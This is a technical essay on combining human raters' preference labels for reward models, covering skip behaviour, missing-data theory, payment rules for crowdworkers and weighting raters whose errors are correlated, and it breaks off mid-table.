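Unequal raters don't always cause this problem. *Whose Vote Should Count More*, by Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, introduced GLAD, a model for combining image labels from people of unknown skill. It gives each rater an ability $\alpha_i$ and each item an easiness $\beta_j$. In the notation of Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima's *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023), rater $i$ is right on item $j$ with probability $\sigma(\alpha_i\beta_j)$, so the rater's log-odds weight on that item is $\alpha_i\beta_j$.

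At a level with easiness $\beta_d$, the votes then shift the log odds towards A by

$$\beta_d\Big(\sum_{i \text{ votes A}} \alpha_i - \sum_{i \text{ votes B}} \alpha_i\Big).$$

The bracket is the same at every level, so the same response wins at every level and also in the sum over levels. If skipping depends only on the rater and the difficulty, a vote weighted by $\alpha_i$ is therefore still the best rule, whatever the pattern of skips. Identical raters are the special case in which all the $\alpha_i$ are equal.

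The expert and the novices don't fit this form, since their weights are equal on easy items and differ by a factor of seven on hard ones. They are closer to a model in which difficulty lowers everyone's log-odds by the same amount. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) includes such a model, where a rater's log-odds of being right equal ability minus difficulty. Suppose a rater with ability 3 disagrees with two raters who each have ability 2. On an item of difficulty 0, the two outweigh the one by 4 to 3. On an item of difficulty 1.5, the single rater's weight falls to 1.5 and the others' to 0.5 each, so the single rater wins by 1.5 to 1. Under GLAD, halving the easiness would halve all three weights, and the two would still win.

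Han and colleagues fitted seven models to dentists' ratings of X-rays and to crowd workers' judgments of sentence pairs. On both datasets, the model that predicted best subtracts difficulty from ability and multiplies the difference by a second item factor. In that model, raters' relative weights change with difficulty, which is some reason to take the problem seriously. However, none of the seven models used GLAD's pure product form, and fitting any of them without known answers has its own difficulties.

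### What the record has to contain

Suppose the record for a comparison shows only that the expert chose A and two novices chose B. The probability that A is better depends on how the record came about:

| What happened | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|
| Two novices saw the comparison and had to answer | 0.61 |
| Two novices saw it, could have skipped, and answered | 0.38 |
| The same, and one more novice skipped | 0.62 |
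| The same, and two more skipped | 0.71 |
| The same, and three more skipped | 0.72 |

All five rows have the same three votes, yet a single skip is enough to change the best choice from B to A. The gap between the first two rows is perhaps more surprising, because neither contains a skip. Novices answer 90% of easy items and only 40% of hard ones, so when two of them choose to answer, the item is more likely to be easy and their votes are more reliable. If they had to answer, the fact that they did is not evidence of how hard the item is.

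Developers should therefore record skips separately from comparisons that a rater never saw, and also record whether a rater was allowed to skip. Suppose a developer randomly assigns half of all comparisons to the expert and all five novices, and the other half to the expert and two novices. When exactly two novices answer and both oppose the expert, a developer who recorded skips separately from non-assignment can follow the expert in the first group and the novices in the second, and will be right 68% of the time. A developer who recorded both as the same kind of blank can do no better than follow the expert every time, which is right 55% of the time.

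This assumes that assignment is random. If a coordinator sends difficult comparisons to more raters, the assignment is also evidence of difficulty, and the record should include the coordinator's judgment too.

Ueda and colleagues use a single indicator for whether a worker's label on an item exists, which doesn't distinguish items the worker skipped from items the worker was never assigned. Their method divides each vote by the estimated probability that the label would exist, so that people who answer many items don't dominate the result. In simulations, this improved the majority vote when frequent answerers were less accurate than other workers and made it worse when they were at least as accurate. The correction suits a dataset in which careless workers rush through hundreds of items. It would backfire with the novices. If it estimated their answering rates correctly, it would count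 a novice's vote as 1/0.9, or 1.11, on an easy item and 1/0.4, or 2.5, on a hard one, giving novices the most influence where they are least reliable.

### Accuracy on answered items and on all items

Selective skipping also makes raters look more accurate than they are. A novice in the example is right on 83% of the comparisons they answer. If they had to answer the rest, they would be right on only 61% of those, because six in seven are hard, and their accuracy across all comparisons would be 75%. Experiments with paid workers show signs of the same effect. *Double or Nothing* (2014) reports far fewer errors among attempted questions when workers could skip. *Millionaire* (2018) reports an extremely low share of wrong answers on a speech task and attributes it to people skipping difficult clips and answering a few easy ones.

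If difficulty plays no part in skipping, a rater's accuracy on answered items matches their accuracy on all items. If difficulty does play a part and the developer still wants fixed log-odds weights, accuracy on answered items is the right input, as long as the same raters keep working under the same rules. Using the novices' accuracy on all items would not change the outcome in the example. Their weight would fall to 1.10, but two of them would still outvote the expert by 2.20 to 1.95.

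The difference starts to matter when the rules on skipping change. If a developer removes the skip button, raters whose measured accuracy was 83% will give votes that are right 75% of the time. Conversely, a qualifying test that doesn't allow skipping would understate the accuracy of the votes these raters later choose to give.

Skipping also matters when a developer compares raters who skip different items. Suppose a cautious novice never answers a hard item and is right on 95% of easy ones. The novice's measured accuracy is 0.95, against 0.875 for the expert, and their log-odds weights are 2.94 and 1.95. The expert is just as accurate on easy items and gets a lower weight only because they also attempt hard ones. When the two disagree, the item is always easy, so each is equally likely to be right, but the fixed weights give the novice's choice a probability of 0.73.

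When a developer requires a minimum number of answers per comparison, skipping also makes hard items scarcer in the training data. For example, keeping only the comparisons that at least three of the five novices answered retains 99% of easy items and 32% of hard ones. Hard items then make up 24% of the dataset instead of half. Agreement among raters and measured accuracy both rise, partly because the developer has discarded most of the comparisons on which the reward model needed more training.

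### Missing at random and not at random

Statisticians describe these situations with standard terms that go back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) carefully set out the definitions in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* because the literature had used them inconsistently. The definitions can be explained with two tables, one containing the votes that all raters would have cast and the other marking which of those votes are blank. Votes are missing completely at random if the probability of the pattern of blanks doesn't depend on any of the votes. They are missing at random if, given the recorded votes, that probability doesn't depend on the missing ones. Otherwise they are missing not at random.

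If items are assigned to raters at random, the missing votes are missing completely at random. If a developer asks a third person only when the first two disagree, the third vote is missing at random, because whether it is missing depends only on votes already recorded. In either case, an analysis can usually ignore why votes are missing, provided the parameters that govern which votes are missing are separate from those that govern the votes themselves.

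When novices skip hard items, their votes are missing not at random, even though a novice in the example never skips because of the vote they would have cast. In the case where the expert chose A, two novices chose B and three skipped, the probability of exactly this pattern of skips is 3.3% if the three would all have voted for A, and 1.4% if they would all have voted for B. The first probability is higher because a panel that would have split evenly is probably facing a hard item, and novices skip hard items. The pattern of skips therefore depends on the missing votes through the item's difficulty, which nobody recorded.

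Rubin originally worded the condition to cover only the pattern of blanks that actually occurred, as Seaman and colleagues point out, while most later authors require it to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. Under Rubin's wording, a table with no blanks cannot fail the condition. Yet when the two novices could have skipped but answered, their willingness to answer lowered the probability of A from 0.61 to 0.38. The condition concerns the votes, whereas the developer wants to know the correct response, which is missing from every record. Someone who checks only for blanks among the votes could wrongly conclude that participation carries no information.

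When data are missing not at random, an unbiased analysis has to model which measurements are missing along with the measurements themselves. *A Shared Parameter Model for Systolic Blood Pressure* (2022) does this for participants who drop out of a health study by assuming that one hidden variable affects both what a person's measurement would be and whether it is missing. *Handling non-ignorable dropouts in longitudinal data* (2014) notes that researchers have used both continuous and discrete hidden variables for this. The sum over easy and hard items is a small model of the discrete kind, with difficulty as the hidden variable.

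Educational testing has the closest parallel to raters' skips. Guo and Xu (2019), in *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items*, model questions that a student passed over separately from questions at the end of the test that the student never reached. They also allow a student's ability to be correlated with their tendency to leave blanks. In simulations with up to 47% of answers missing, their model estimated the questions' properties more accurately than an analysis that deleted incomplete records. The parallel isn't exact. A student who runs out of time may be slow or weak, whereas we learn nothing about a rater from a comparison the developer never assigned to them. Examiners also have an answer key, so they can check whether students who leave blanks tend to get other questions wrong.

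Even within one test, why people leave blanks can vary by subject. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) analyses a questionnaire with sections on mathematics, logic and verbal comprehension. Ability strongly affected whether people answered a group of questions found mostly in the mathematics section, but only weakly affected whether they answered the others. If raters behave similarly, a skip might be good evidence of difficulty when they are comparing two proofs, but almost no evidence of it when they are comparing two poems.

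## Do raters skip the items they would get wrong?

The earlier example assumed that novices skip 60% of hard comparisons and 10% of easy ones. The evidence on real raters is mixed, probably in part because their pay differed. Crowd workers who could lose their whole bonus for one wrong answer made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted. University students who rated AI-generated videos for course credit seldom skipped and showed no clear tendency to skip the hard videos.

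### A payment rule that makes skipping worthwhile

Crowd workers usually earn money for each question they complete, so an unsure worker does better by guessing than by skipping. Nihar Shah and Dengyong Zhou designed the payment rule in *Double or Nothing* to remove this incentive. The developer chooses a confidence threshold $T$ and hides $G$ questions with known answers among the others. Only the hidden questions determine the worker's bonus. If the largest possible bonus is $M$ and the worker gets $C$ of the hidden questions right, then

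$$\text{bonus} = \begin{cases} M\,T^{\,G-C} & \text{if none of the attempted hidden questions is wrong,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The example in *Double or Nothing* has three hidden questions, a threshold of one half and a maximum of 80 cents. The bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer. A rater who answers two questions correctly earns 40 cents by skipping the third and nothing by getting it wrong.

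A threshold of one half wouldn't work for comparisons between two responses, because a rater is always at least 50% confident in the answer they prefer. With a threshold of 2/3 and the same maximum, the bonus starts at 23.7 cents and each correct answer multiplies it by 1.5. Answering with confidence $p$ therefore multiplies the expected bonus by $1.5p$, while skipping leaves it unchanged, so answering raises the expected bonus only if $p$ is above 2/3. Suppose a rater has confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on the three hidden questions. Answering the first two and skipping the third gives an expected bonus of 38.4 cents, against 34.6 cents for answering all three. Since the rater doesn't know which questions are hidden, the same reasoning applies to every question.

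Milder rules can also reward skipping. The developer could divide the 80 cents equally among the three hidden questions, and pay the full share for a correct answer, two thirds of it for a skip and nothing for a mistake. But someone who guessed every time would earn 40 cents on average, compared with 10 cents under the harsher rule. Shah and Zhou prove that theirs is the only rule that rewards skipping exactly when confidence is below the threshold and pays no bonus to a worker whose attempted answers are all wrong. They also show that the developer cannot deny the bonus to people who skip everything, because a worker who knew nothing could then earn it only by guessing.

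The proof assumes that workers know their own confidence and want to maximize their average earnings. A cautious worker would skip more. For example, with a threshold of 2/3, a worker who values money in proportion to its square root would answer only above a confidence of 0.82. Shah and Zhou think this matters little in practice, because people who do tens or hundreds of small tasks a day soon earn close to the average.

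### Fewer errors, for more than one possible reason

In 2013, Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Their nine tasks included spotting the Golden Gate Bridge in 21 photographs, naming the breed of dog in 85 images and transcribing blurry text. Each task had three versions, and 35 workers completed each version, for a total of 945 completed tasks. In the ordinary version, workers could not skip and earned a fixed amount for each hidden question they got right. The second version added an "I'm not sure" option and the double-or-nothing bonus. The third also asked workers how confident they were in each answer.

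The drop in errors on attempted questions came at a similar or lower total cost in most tasks. Skipping left fewer answers to combine, so Shah and Zhou checked whether the final labels were still better. For the five multiple-choice tasks, they repeatedly drew 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 workers at random and took a majority vote. The vote was wrong less often in most cases when workers could skip, and in many the error rate fell by half or more. The paper gives these error rates only as bar charts, without exact percentages.

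These results are consistent with people skipping the questions they would get wrong, but they don't prove it. The ordinary and skip versions had different workers, options and pay. Workers who could lose their whole bonus may have looked more carefully at every photograph. Suppose workers get 30% of questions wrong in the ordinary version, while in the skip version they skip 25% and get 15% of the rest wrong. If skipping were the only difference, they would have got 75% of the skipped questions wrong. That is much worse than guessing between two options, so greater care would probably explain part of the improvement. One could test this directly by asking workers to answer a random sample of the questions they had skipped.

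The experiments also can't show how much of the effect came from the money. The instructions asked workers to use the "I'm not sure" option wisely, and that request alone may have changed their behaviour. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and did not expect moderate changes in the payments to alter the results much, because workers had only brief exposure to the payment rule.

Even if people skip the right questions, skipping doesn't always make a majority vote more accurate. Suppose each worker knows the answer half the time and otherwise guesses. If three workers must all answer, the majority is wrong 15.6% of the time. If they skip instead of guessing, the error falls to 6.3%, because the result is in doubt only when all three skip. The gain mostly disappears if confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 and workers skip below 0.75. Skipping then lowers the error of five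 workers slightly, from 10.4% to 9.5%, but raises that of three workers from 15.6% to 16.2%. Shah and Zhou simulated both situations and reported a consistent advantage for skipping, but the exact calculation doesn't support this for three workers in the second situation.

### Few skips when students rated AI-generated videos

In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) recruited 459 participants from North American universities and offered them extra course credit. The participants scored 2,000 AI-generated videos from 1 to 5 on several questions, such as whether the video matched its prompt and whether objects obeyed gravity. Each person rated about 13 videos, and each video received about three sets of ratings.

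Lin and colleagues checked whether difficulty led raters to skip videos. They sorted the videos into four difficulty groups by how much the raters' scores differed, with about 30% in the hardest group. The overall skip rate was low and had no clear correlation with difficulty. Raters spent the most time on the hardest videos, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that raters were not systematically skipping those videos.

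The longer times suggest that people who rated hard videos took care over them, but that could be true even if other people skipped the same videos. Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. A video that everyone misjudges in the same way would count as easy, and with only three sets of ratings, some videos will land in the hardest group by chance. Both problems could hide a link between difficulty and skipping.

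Raters can also avoid a hard judgment without skipping. On a scale from 1 to 5, an unsure person can choose 3. Lin and colleagues found that raters were slightly more likely to give a video the same score on every question if it was in the hardest group. The study removed raters who did this habitually, but an occasional non-answer looks like any other rating. A developer who counted only explicit skips would underestimate how often raters had no real opinion.

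Still, if raters seldom skip, there is less to gain from treating skips as evidence of difficulty. Suppose they skip 2% of easy comparisons and 4% of hard ones. Each skip doubles the odds that a comparison is hard, but a panel of five would produce at least one skip on only 10% of easy comparisons and 18% of hard ones. On the rest, the absence of skips would barely change those odds.

Neither study asked people to choose between two AI responses. A photograph either shows the Golden Gate Bridge or doesn't, but someone who struggles to choose between two essays may be reading two that are equally good. The payment rule would also be harder to use for comparing AI responses, because the developer needs hidden comparisons whose correct answers are beyond dispute.

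### When pay rewards answering

The table shows what a rater gains from answering or skipping under several payment schemes, where $p$ is the rater's confidence in their preferred answer. In the last three rows, the bonus depends only on hidden questions with known answers.

| Pay rule | Value of answering | Value of skipping | What pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee per answer | 1 | 0 | Answer everything |
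| Same fee for an answer or a skip | 1 | 1 | Skip whatever takes effort |
| Bonus for each correct answer | $p$ | 0 | Answer everything |
| The same, with partial credit $T$ for a skip | $p$ | $T$ | Skip when $p$ is below $T$ |
| Double or nothing | Multiplies the bonus by $p/T$ | Leaves the bonus unchanged | Skip when $p$ is below $T$ |

Li and colleagues call workers greedy if they answer every question to earn more, even when they are only guessing. Greedy workers are a particular problem for their method for anonymous crowds, where the developer doesn't know any individual's accuracy. Each worker answers several yes-or-no questions about an object, and someone who answers $n$ of them gets a weight of $\mu^{-n}$, where $\mu$ is the average accuracy of the crowd. If $\mu$ is 0.75, the weight is 1.33 for one answer, 1.78 for two and 2.37 for three. Li and colleagues choose these weights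 to maximize the average weight on the correct category while keeping the total weight fixed. They argue that people who answer more questions are likely to be better at them.

If that is true, the number of questions a worker answers is useful information. Suppose half the workers answer 90% of questions with an accuracy of 0.9, and the other half answer 50% with an accuracy of 0.6. Workers who answer all three questions have an average accuracy of 0.86, and those who answer only one have an average of 0.62. Their log-odds weights are 1.78 and 0.49, a much larger ratio than the rule gives.

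But in Li and colleagues' simulations with honest workers, a worker's accuracy was unrelated to how many questions they answered. By the earlier derivation for independent raters, every answer should then get the same weight. Li and colleagues compare their method with a majority vote in which unsure workers had to guess, so the improvement they report must come from letting workers skip.

Greedy workers make the weights harmful because those who guess most get the most influence. Li and colleagues consider discarding everyone who answered every question, which also removes honest workers who never needed to skip. In one simulated crowd of 15 workers with three questions each, discarding them became the better choice once about 34% of workers were greedy. The cutoff is higher when honest workers are more accurate and skip less, since their good answers then offset more of the guesses.

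The developer also has to estimate what share of workers are greedy. Li and colleagues do this from the number of questions each worker answered. When the true share was 20%, their estimate was 26%. Estimating the share is difficult because an honest worker with no reason to skip looks exactly like a greedy one.

In preference labelling, how well a complete record identifies guessers would depend on the usual skip rate. If honest raters skip 10% of comparisons, almost none of them will complete 100 comparisons without skipping, so a complete record is suspicious. If they skip 1% and see only 13 comparisons each, 88% will have a complete record, and discarding those raters would remove most of the dataset. Hidden comparisons with known answers would identify guessers more directly, and log-odds weights would then give them almost no influence. Li and colleagues avoid hidden questions because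 developers need a large supply to keep workers from recognizing repeats.

### Reporting confidence instead of skipping

A developer can learn from a skip that a rater was unsure, but not which way the rater leaned. In the third version of their experiment, Shah and Zhou let workers mark each answer as "absolutely sure" or "moderately sure", or skip. For the Golden Gate Bridge task, an "absolutely sure" answer multiplied the bonus by 1.5 if correct and reduced it to zero if wrong. A "moderately sure" answer multiplied the bonus by 1.4 if correct and halved it if wrong. Workers therefore maximize their expected bonus by skipping when their confidence is below 0.56, choosing "moderately sure" between 0.56 and 0.83, and choosing "absolutely sure" above that. Answers with higher reported confidence were correct more often.

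In *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?*, Li and Varshney (2017) got a less encouraging result when they extended the model of anonymous workers to let people skip a question or attach a confidence level to their answer. The confidence levels did not improve the final classification under their weighting rule, and they advise developers to offer a skip option without asking for confidence.

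That advice doesn't apply to a developer who knows how accurate raters are at each confidence level. Suppose three raters make independent errors. Each is "absolutely sure" on half of all comparisons and right on 95% of those, and "moderately sure" on the other half and right on 65% of those.

| How the developer treats "moderately sure" answers | Accuracy of the combined label |
|---|---|
| Counts them like any other answer | 0.896 |
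| Lets raters skip instead | 0.899 |
| Uses a separate log-odds weight for each confidence level | 0.932 |

Skipping barely helps here, because it discards answers that are still better than guesses. The separate weights use those answers without letting them outvote a more confident rater. The developer would need enough comparisons with known answers to measure accuracy at each level, and raters would have to use the levels consistently. Shah and Zhou also point out that a finer scale takes workers more time and tends to make their answers noisier.

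### Would a rater skip for the good of the group?

Economists have studied people who abstain because they want the group to decide correctly. In *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1996), Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that poorly informed voters can prefer to abstain even if voting is free and they lean towards one option. Suppose one voter is right 90% of the time, another is right 60% of the time, and a coin toss settles disagreements. If both vote, the group is right 75% of the time. If the weaker voter abstains, the group is right 90% of the time. The weaker voter affects the result only when the two disagree, and in those cases the stronger voter is right 86% of the time.

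*Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) considers people whose expertise varies continuously. The least informed abstain, but moderately informed people keep voting even in a very large group, because their numbers partly make up for their lower expertise. Under simple majority in a large group, people should abstain if their log-odds weight is less than half that of someone with the average accuracy of those who vote. If accuracy is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the cutoff is 0.71, so about 59% vote.

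Paid raters don't see each other's votes, but neither do the voters in these models, so this alone doesn't rule out such reasoning. The voters work out when their own vote would change the result, so they must care about the result and know how the group combines votes and roughly how accurate the others are. A rater who earns a fee for each comparison usually has no financial stake in the combined label, and may not know how many other people are rating the same item. If the developer paid a bonus for agreeing with the majority, the rater would have a reason to think about the others, but only to predict their votes. The rater might then withhold a correct judgment that few people share, either by skipping or by voting the other way.

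Abstaining for the group's sake also makes sense mainly when all votes count equally, since a skip never raises accuracy under log-odds weights.

The effort of taking part applies more directly to raters. Each extra vote adds less to the group's accuracy as the group grows. Among raters with an accuracy of 0.7, a twenty-first vote adds only 0.6 percentage points. A volunteer who cares about the result will abstain when this gain doesn't justify the effort of voting, so more volunteers will abstain as the group grows.

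A paid rater weighs the same effort against the fee. If a skip earns as much as an answer, the rater saves the most time by skipping long or difficult comparisons, including some that they would have judged correctly. If a skip earns nothing, the easiest way to get paid for a difficult comparison is to guess quickly, and the developer records the guess as an ordinary vote.

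## What weights are best when raters share mistakes?

When raters share mistakes, a rater's best weight depends on which other raters are on the panel and which of them answered. Log-odds weights don't account for this, so the same judgment counts several times if several raters repeat it. A weighted vote is often still the best rule, with smaller weights for raters who tend to err together, but for some patterns of shared error no set of weights gives the best rule.

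### Three copies and one independent rater

Suppose three raters each have an accuracy of 0.7 and always give the same answer, perhaps because they follow the same checklist. A fourth rater has an accuracy of 0.8 and errs independently of them. The first three vote for A and the fourth votes for B. Each of the three has a log-odds weight of 0.85, so A wins by 2.54 to 1.39, and the formula for independent raters gives A a probability of 0.76. But because the three always agree, their votes should count as one. The correct odds on B are (0.8/0.2) × (0.3/0.7), or 1.71, so B is better with probability 0.63.

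With log-odds weights, the copies outvote the fourth rater whenever they disagree, so the panel is right 70% of the time. The fourth rater alone would be right 80% of the time. A developer who knew only the four accuracies and assumed independence would expect the panel to be right 85% of the time.

The copies should have a combined weight of 0.85, which is 0.28 each when all three answer. If two of them skip at random, no information is lost, so the remaining copy's weight should rise to 0.85. If it stayed at 0.28, one opposing rater of accuracy 0.6 would outvote the copy by 0.41 to 0.28, although the copy would be right with probability 0.61. A copy's weight therefore has to depend on which other copies answer, unlike an independent rater's weight, which can stay the same whoever else answers.

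Skips by copies can also make a panel with log-odds weights more accurate, which never happens when raters are independent. If each copy skips 40% of comparisons at random, two or more of them answer only 65% of the time. The fourth rater decides the rest, and the panel's overall accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.735. The skips help only by reducing the double counting. The copies' answers are no more accurate than before, so the gain doesn't show that they skipped the comparisons they would have got wrong.

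### When agreement is a bad sign

In an example from Shapley and Grofman, one of three raters is certain to be wrong on each comparison, and nobody knows which. An opponent might have just enough money to bribe one of them. The other two are each independently right with probability 0.9, so each rater's overall accuracy is 0.6.

| Number of raters who are right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
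| Probability | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0 |

A majority vote of these three raters is right 81% of the time, compared with 65% for a majority of three independent raters with the same individual accuracy, because these raters seldom make the same mistake. But when they all agree, they are always wrong. The best rule follows the majority in a 2 to 1 vote and picks the opposite of a unanimous vote, which makes it right 82% of the time. No weights can produce this rule. For A to win every 2 to 1 vote in its favor, the weights of any two raters must add up to more than the third's. Adding these three inequalities shows that the total weight is positive, so A must also win when all three raters choose it.

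Shapley and Grofman give a general condition for raters who are interchangeable. Let $p(k)$ be the probability that exactly $k$ of $N$ raters are right. A majority of $k$ is then right with probability

$$\frac{p(k)}{p(k)+p(N-k)},$$

and weighted voting is optimal if and only if $p(k) > p(N-k)$ for every $k$ above $N/2$. The example fails the condition because $p(3)$ is 0 while $p(0)$ is 0.01.

Raters who tend to make the same mistakes can fail it too. In a common model, each voter follows an opinion leader with probability $\pi$ and otherwise relies on their own judgment. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) shows that if the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, any two votes have a correlation of $\pi^2$. For raters, the leader could be advice in the guidelines that is sometimes wrong.

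Suppose 21 raters of accuracy 0.7 each follow such a leader half the time. Each rater is then right with probability 0.85 when the leader is right, and 0.35 when the leader is wrong. If the vote is 18 to 3 for A, A is better with probability 0.96. But if the vote is 13 to 8 for A, B is better with probability 0.88, because that is the split to expect when the leader wrongly favours A. With only five raters, the condition still holds and a simple majority is the best rule.

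### Voting by group

Shapley and Grofman also consider nine voters in three independent districts, where the errors within each district follow the pattern of the three-rater example. A simple majority of all nine is right 88.6% of the time. Taking a majority within each district and then a majority of the districts is right 90.5% of the time. The improvement comes from cases where two districts each have two correct votes and the third has none, so the correct answer wins two districts with only four of the nine votes. No weights on the nine individual votes can reproduce this rule.

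Voting by group can also fail badly. Häggström and colleagues prove that for any rule other than a weighted majority, some pattern of dependence makes the rule always wrong even though every voter is right more than half the time. Suppose nine raters form three groups of three. On each comparison, everyone in one group is right and only one person in each of the other two groups is, with the group and the two people chosen at random. Each rater is then right five times in nine on average. A simple majority is always right, by five votes to four, but voting by group is always wrong because most raters in two of the three groups are wrong. Developers therefore need evidence of how errors cluster before they count votes by group.

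Shapley and Grofman suggest a more flexible method for raters who fall into blocs, where raters depend on others in their own bloc but are independent of those in other blocs. The developer finds the best rule within each bloc, measures its accuracy, and gives the bloc's decision the corresponding log-odds weight. The three copies then count as one voter with a weight of 0.85, so the independent rater correctly outvotes them. Shapley and Grofman expect the method to be nearly optimal if the correlations between blocs are small.

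The method doesn't account for how divided a bloc was. If three raters of accuracy 0.7 follow the same leader half the time, their majority is right 74% of the time. The table shows how much their votes add to the log odds in favour of the response most of them chose.

| Method | All three agree | They split 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds weights | 2.54 | 0.85 |
| One weight for the bloc | 1.06 | 1.06 |
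| Exact calculation | 1.65 | 0.55 |

Suppose an independent rater with an accuracy of 0.8, and so a weight of 1.39, joins the bloc's raters. The exact calculation follows the bloc when it is unanimous and the independent rater when it splits, which gives an accuracy of 82.1%. Giving the bloc a single weight means the independent rater always decides, which lowers accuracy to 80%. Log-odds weights lead to the same choices as the exact calculation here, although the resulting confidence is too high. Ignoring a moderate correlation can therefore do less harm than correcting for it crudely.

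Unanimity is also weaker evidence when raters share mistakes. When three independent raters of accuracy 0.7 agree, they are right 93% of the time. The three who share a leader are right 84% of the time when they agree, and three copies of one rater are right only 70% of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, propose comparing how often a panel splits with how often independent raters would. The independent trio would split on 63% of comparisons, while the trio with a leader splits on 47%. They note that a panel may also split less because the questions are easy or the raters differ in accuracy, so a developer has to account for both before attributing a low split rate to shared mistakes.

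### When a weighted vote is still best

Three equal weights of 0.55 would nearly reproduce the exact values in the last table. Dependence between the raters has reduced the weights but has not changed the form of the rule.

Suppose two raters of accuracy 0.7 are both right on 60% of comparisons, both wrong on 20%, and disagree on the other 20%. If they were independent, they would both be right on 49% and both wrong on 9%. When they agree, the odds that they are right are 3 to 1. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so each vote should get half of that, 0.55, instead of the 0.85 it would get if the raters were independent. If both choose A and a third, independent rater of accuracy 0.8 chooses B, A wins by 1.69 to 1.39 with log-odds weights, but B wins by 1.39 to 1.10 with the correct weights.

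Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, extend this to larger panels. They have in mind AI judges that share training data and prompts, but the algebra is the same for people. Let $x_i$ be $+1$ if rater $i$ votes for A and $-1$ if rater $i$ votes for B. When response $y$ is the better one, the probability of a set of votes is

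$$P(x \mid y) = \frac{1}{Z_y}\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i^{y} x_i + \sum_{i<k} W_{ik}^{y}\, x_i x_k\Big).$$

The number $h_i^y$ measures how strongly rater $i$ leans towards A when $y$ is better. The coupling $W_{ik}^y$ is positive if raters $i$ and $k$ vote alike more often than their separate leanings would explain, and negative if they do so less often. $Z_y$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B and taking logarithms gives

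$$\log\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} = b + \sum_i \big(h_i^A - h_i^B\big)x_i + \sum_{i<k}\big(W_{ik}^A - W_{ik}^B\big)x_i x_k,$$

where $b$ does not depend on the votes. If the couplings are the same whichever response is better, the last sum is zero and the best rule is a weighted vote. Rater $i$'s weight is then $h_i^A - h_i^B$. This is generally not the log-odds of the rater's accuracy, because the couplings also affect accuracy. A rater with little judgment of their own can be right often by agreeing with good raters.

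The correct weight can even be negative for a rater who does better than chance. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct an example with three judges, two of whom are usually wrong. Swapping A and B in those two judges' votes gives an equivalent calculation that is easier to follow. The second and third rows show how much the log odds on A change when a rater switches from B to A.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
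|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Change if raters were independent | 3.32 | 3.08 | 4.95 |
| Correct change | 0.26 | −2.13 | 6.27 |

Rater 2 usually sides with the other two, especially when they are wrong. If raters 1 and 3 both choose A, rater 2 joins them 54% of the time when A is better and 91% of the time when B is better. Once the other votes are known, rater 2's vote for A is therefore evidence for B. If raters 1 and 2 choose A and rater 3 chooses B, the formula for independent raters gives a 0.97 probability that A is better, but the correct probability is 0.04. This example shows how wrong log-odds weights can be, but its couplings are very strong, so it doesn't show that the weights are usually this wrong.

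Estimating couplings takes a lot of data. A pool of 50 raters has 1,225 pairs, many of which may never have judged the same comparison. Balasubramanian and colleagues simplify the problem for raters who share one weak hidden influence. The coupling between two raters is then approximately the product of their sensitivities to that influence, so 50 sensitivities can replace 1,225 couplings.

### When pairs of votes count

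If the couplings differ by answer, the last sum stays in the formula, and whether two raters agree is itself evidence about which answer is correct. In the pairwise model, the couplings must be equal if the developer assigns the responses to positions A and B at random and raters ignore position, because swapping the responses then reverses every vote but leaves each product $x_i x_k$ unchanged. Dependence among three raters can still make a weighted vote suboptimal, as in the example where one rater is always wrong, because reversing three votes changes the sign of their product.

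Pairs matter when A and B mean different things. Suppose A is the longer response, the two are equally likely to be better, and a very large number of people vote:

| | Share voting for A | How often |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 93% | Three times in four |
| A is better | 7% | One time in four |
| B is better | 30% | Always |

Each rater is right about 71% of the time when A is better and 70% when B is. A vote as lopsided as 93% to 7% occurs only when A is better, but a rule that uses these accuracies and assumes independence treats a 93% vote for B as overwhelming evidence for B. That rule is wrong on 12.5% of all comparisons, and adding raters doesn't help. The best rule chooses A whenever the vote is nearly unanimous in either direction, and its error falls to zero as the panel grows.

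These numbers satisfy the conditions of a theorem by Balasubramanian and colleagues. They prove that rules that assume judges err independently can keep making errors no matter how many better-than-chance judges a developer adds, even if the developer knows each judge's accuracy exactly. They also prove a similar result for judges who share a hidden influence. The theorems show that such panels can exist, but not how closely real panels resemble them.

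### A skip as a third response

With skips, pairs of raters matter even when the order of the responses is random. Let $v_i$ be $+1$ for a vote for A, $-1$ for a vote for B and 0 for a skip. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be better and raters treat the two positions alike. For two raters, the log odds on A can then always take the form

$$L = v_1\big(w_1 - c_1 v_2^2\big) + v_2\big(w_2 - c_2 v_1^2\big).$$

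Rater 1's vote has weight $w_1 - c_1$ if rater 2 answers, since $v_2^2$ is then 1, and weight $w_1$ if rater 2 skips, since $v_2^2$ is then 0. A skip adds nothing by itself, but it changes the weight of the other rater's vote. For the two raters who are both right on 60% of comparisons and both wrong on 20%, a vote has weight 0.55 if both answer and 0.85 if the other rater skips at random.

A skip can also lower the weight of the remaining vote. Suppose two raters always agree when they both answer, and each is right on 83% of the comparisons they answer. In the first row below, they skip at random. In the second, they have the same accuracies and skip rates as the novices in the earlier example.

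| Why they skip | Weight of each vote if both answer | Weight of one vote if the other skips |
|---|---|---|
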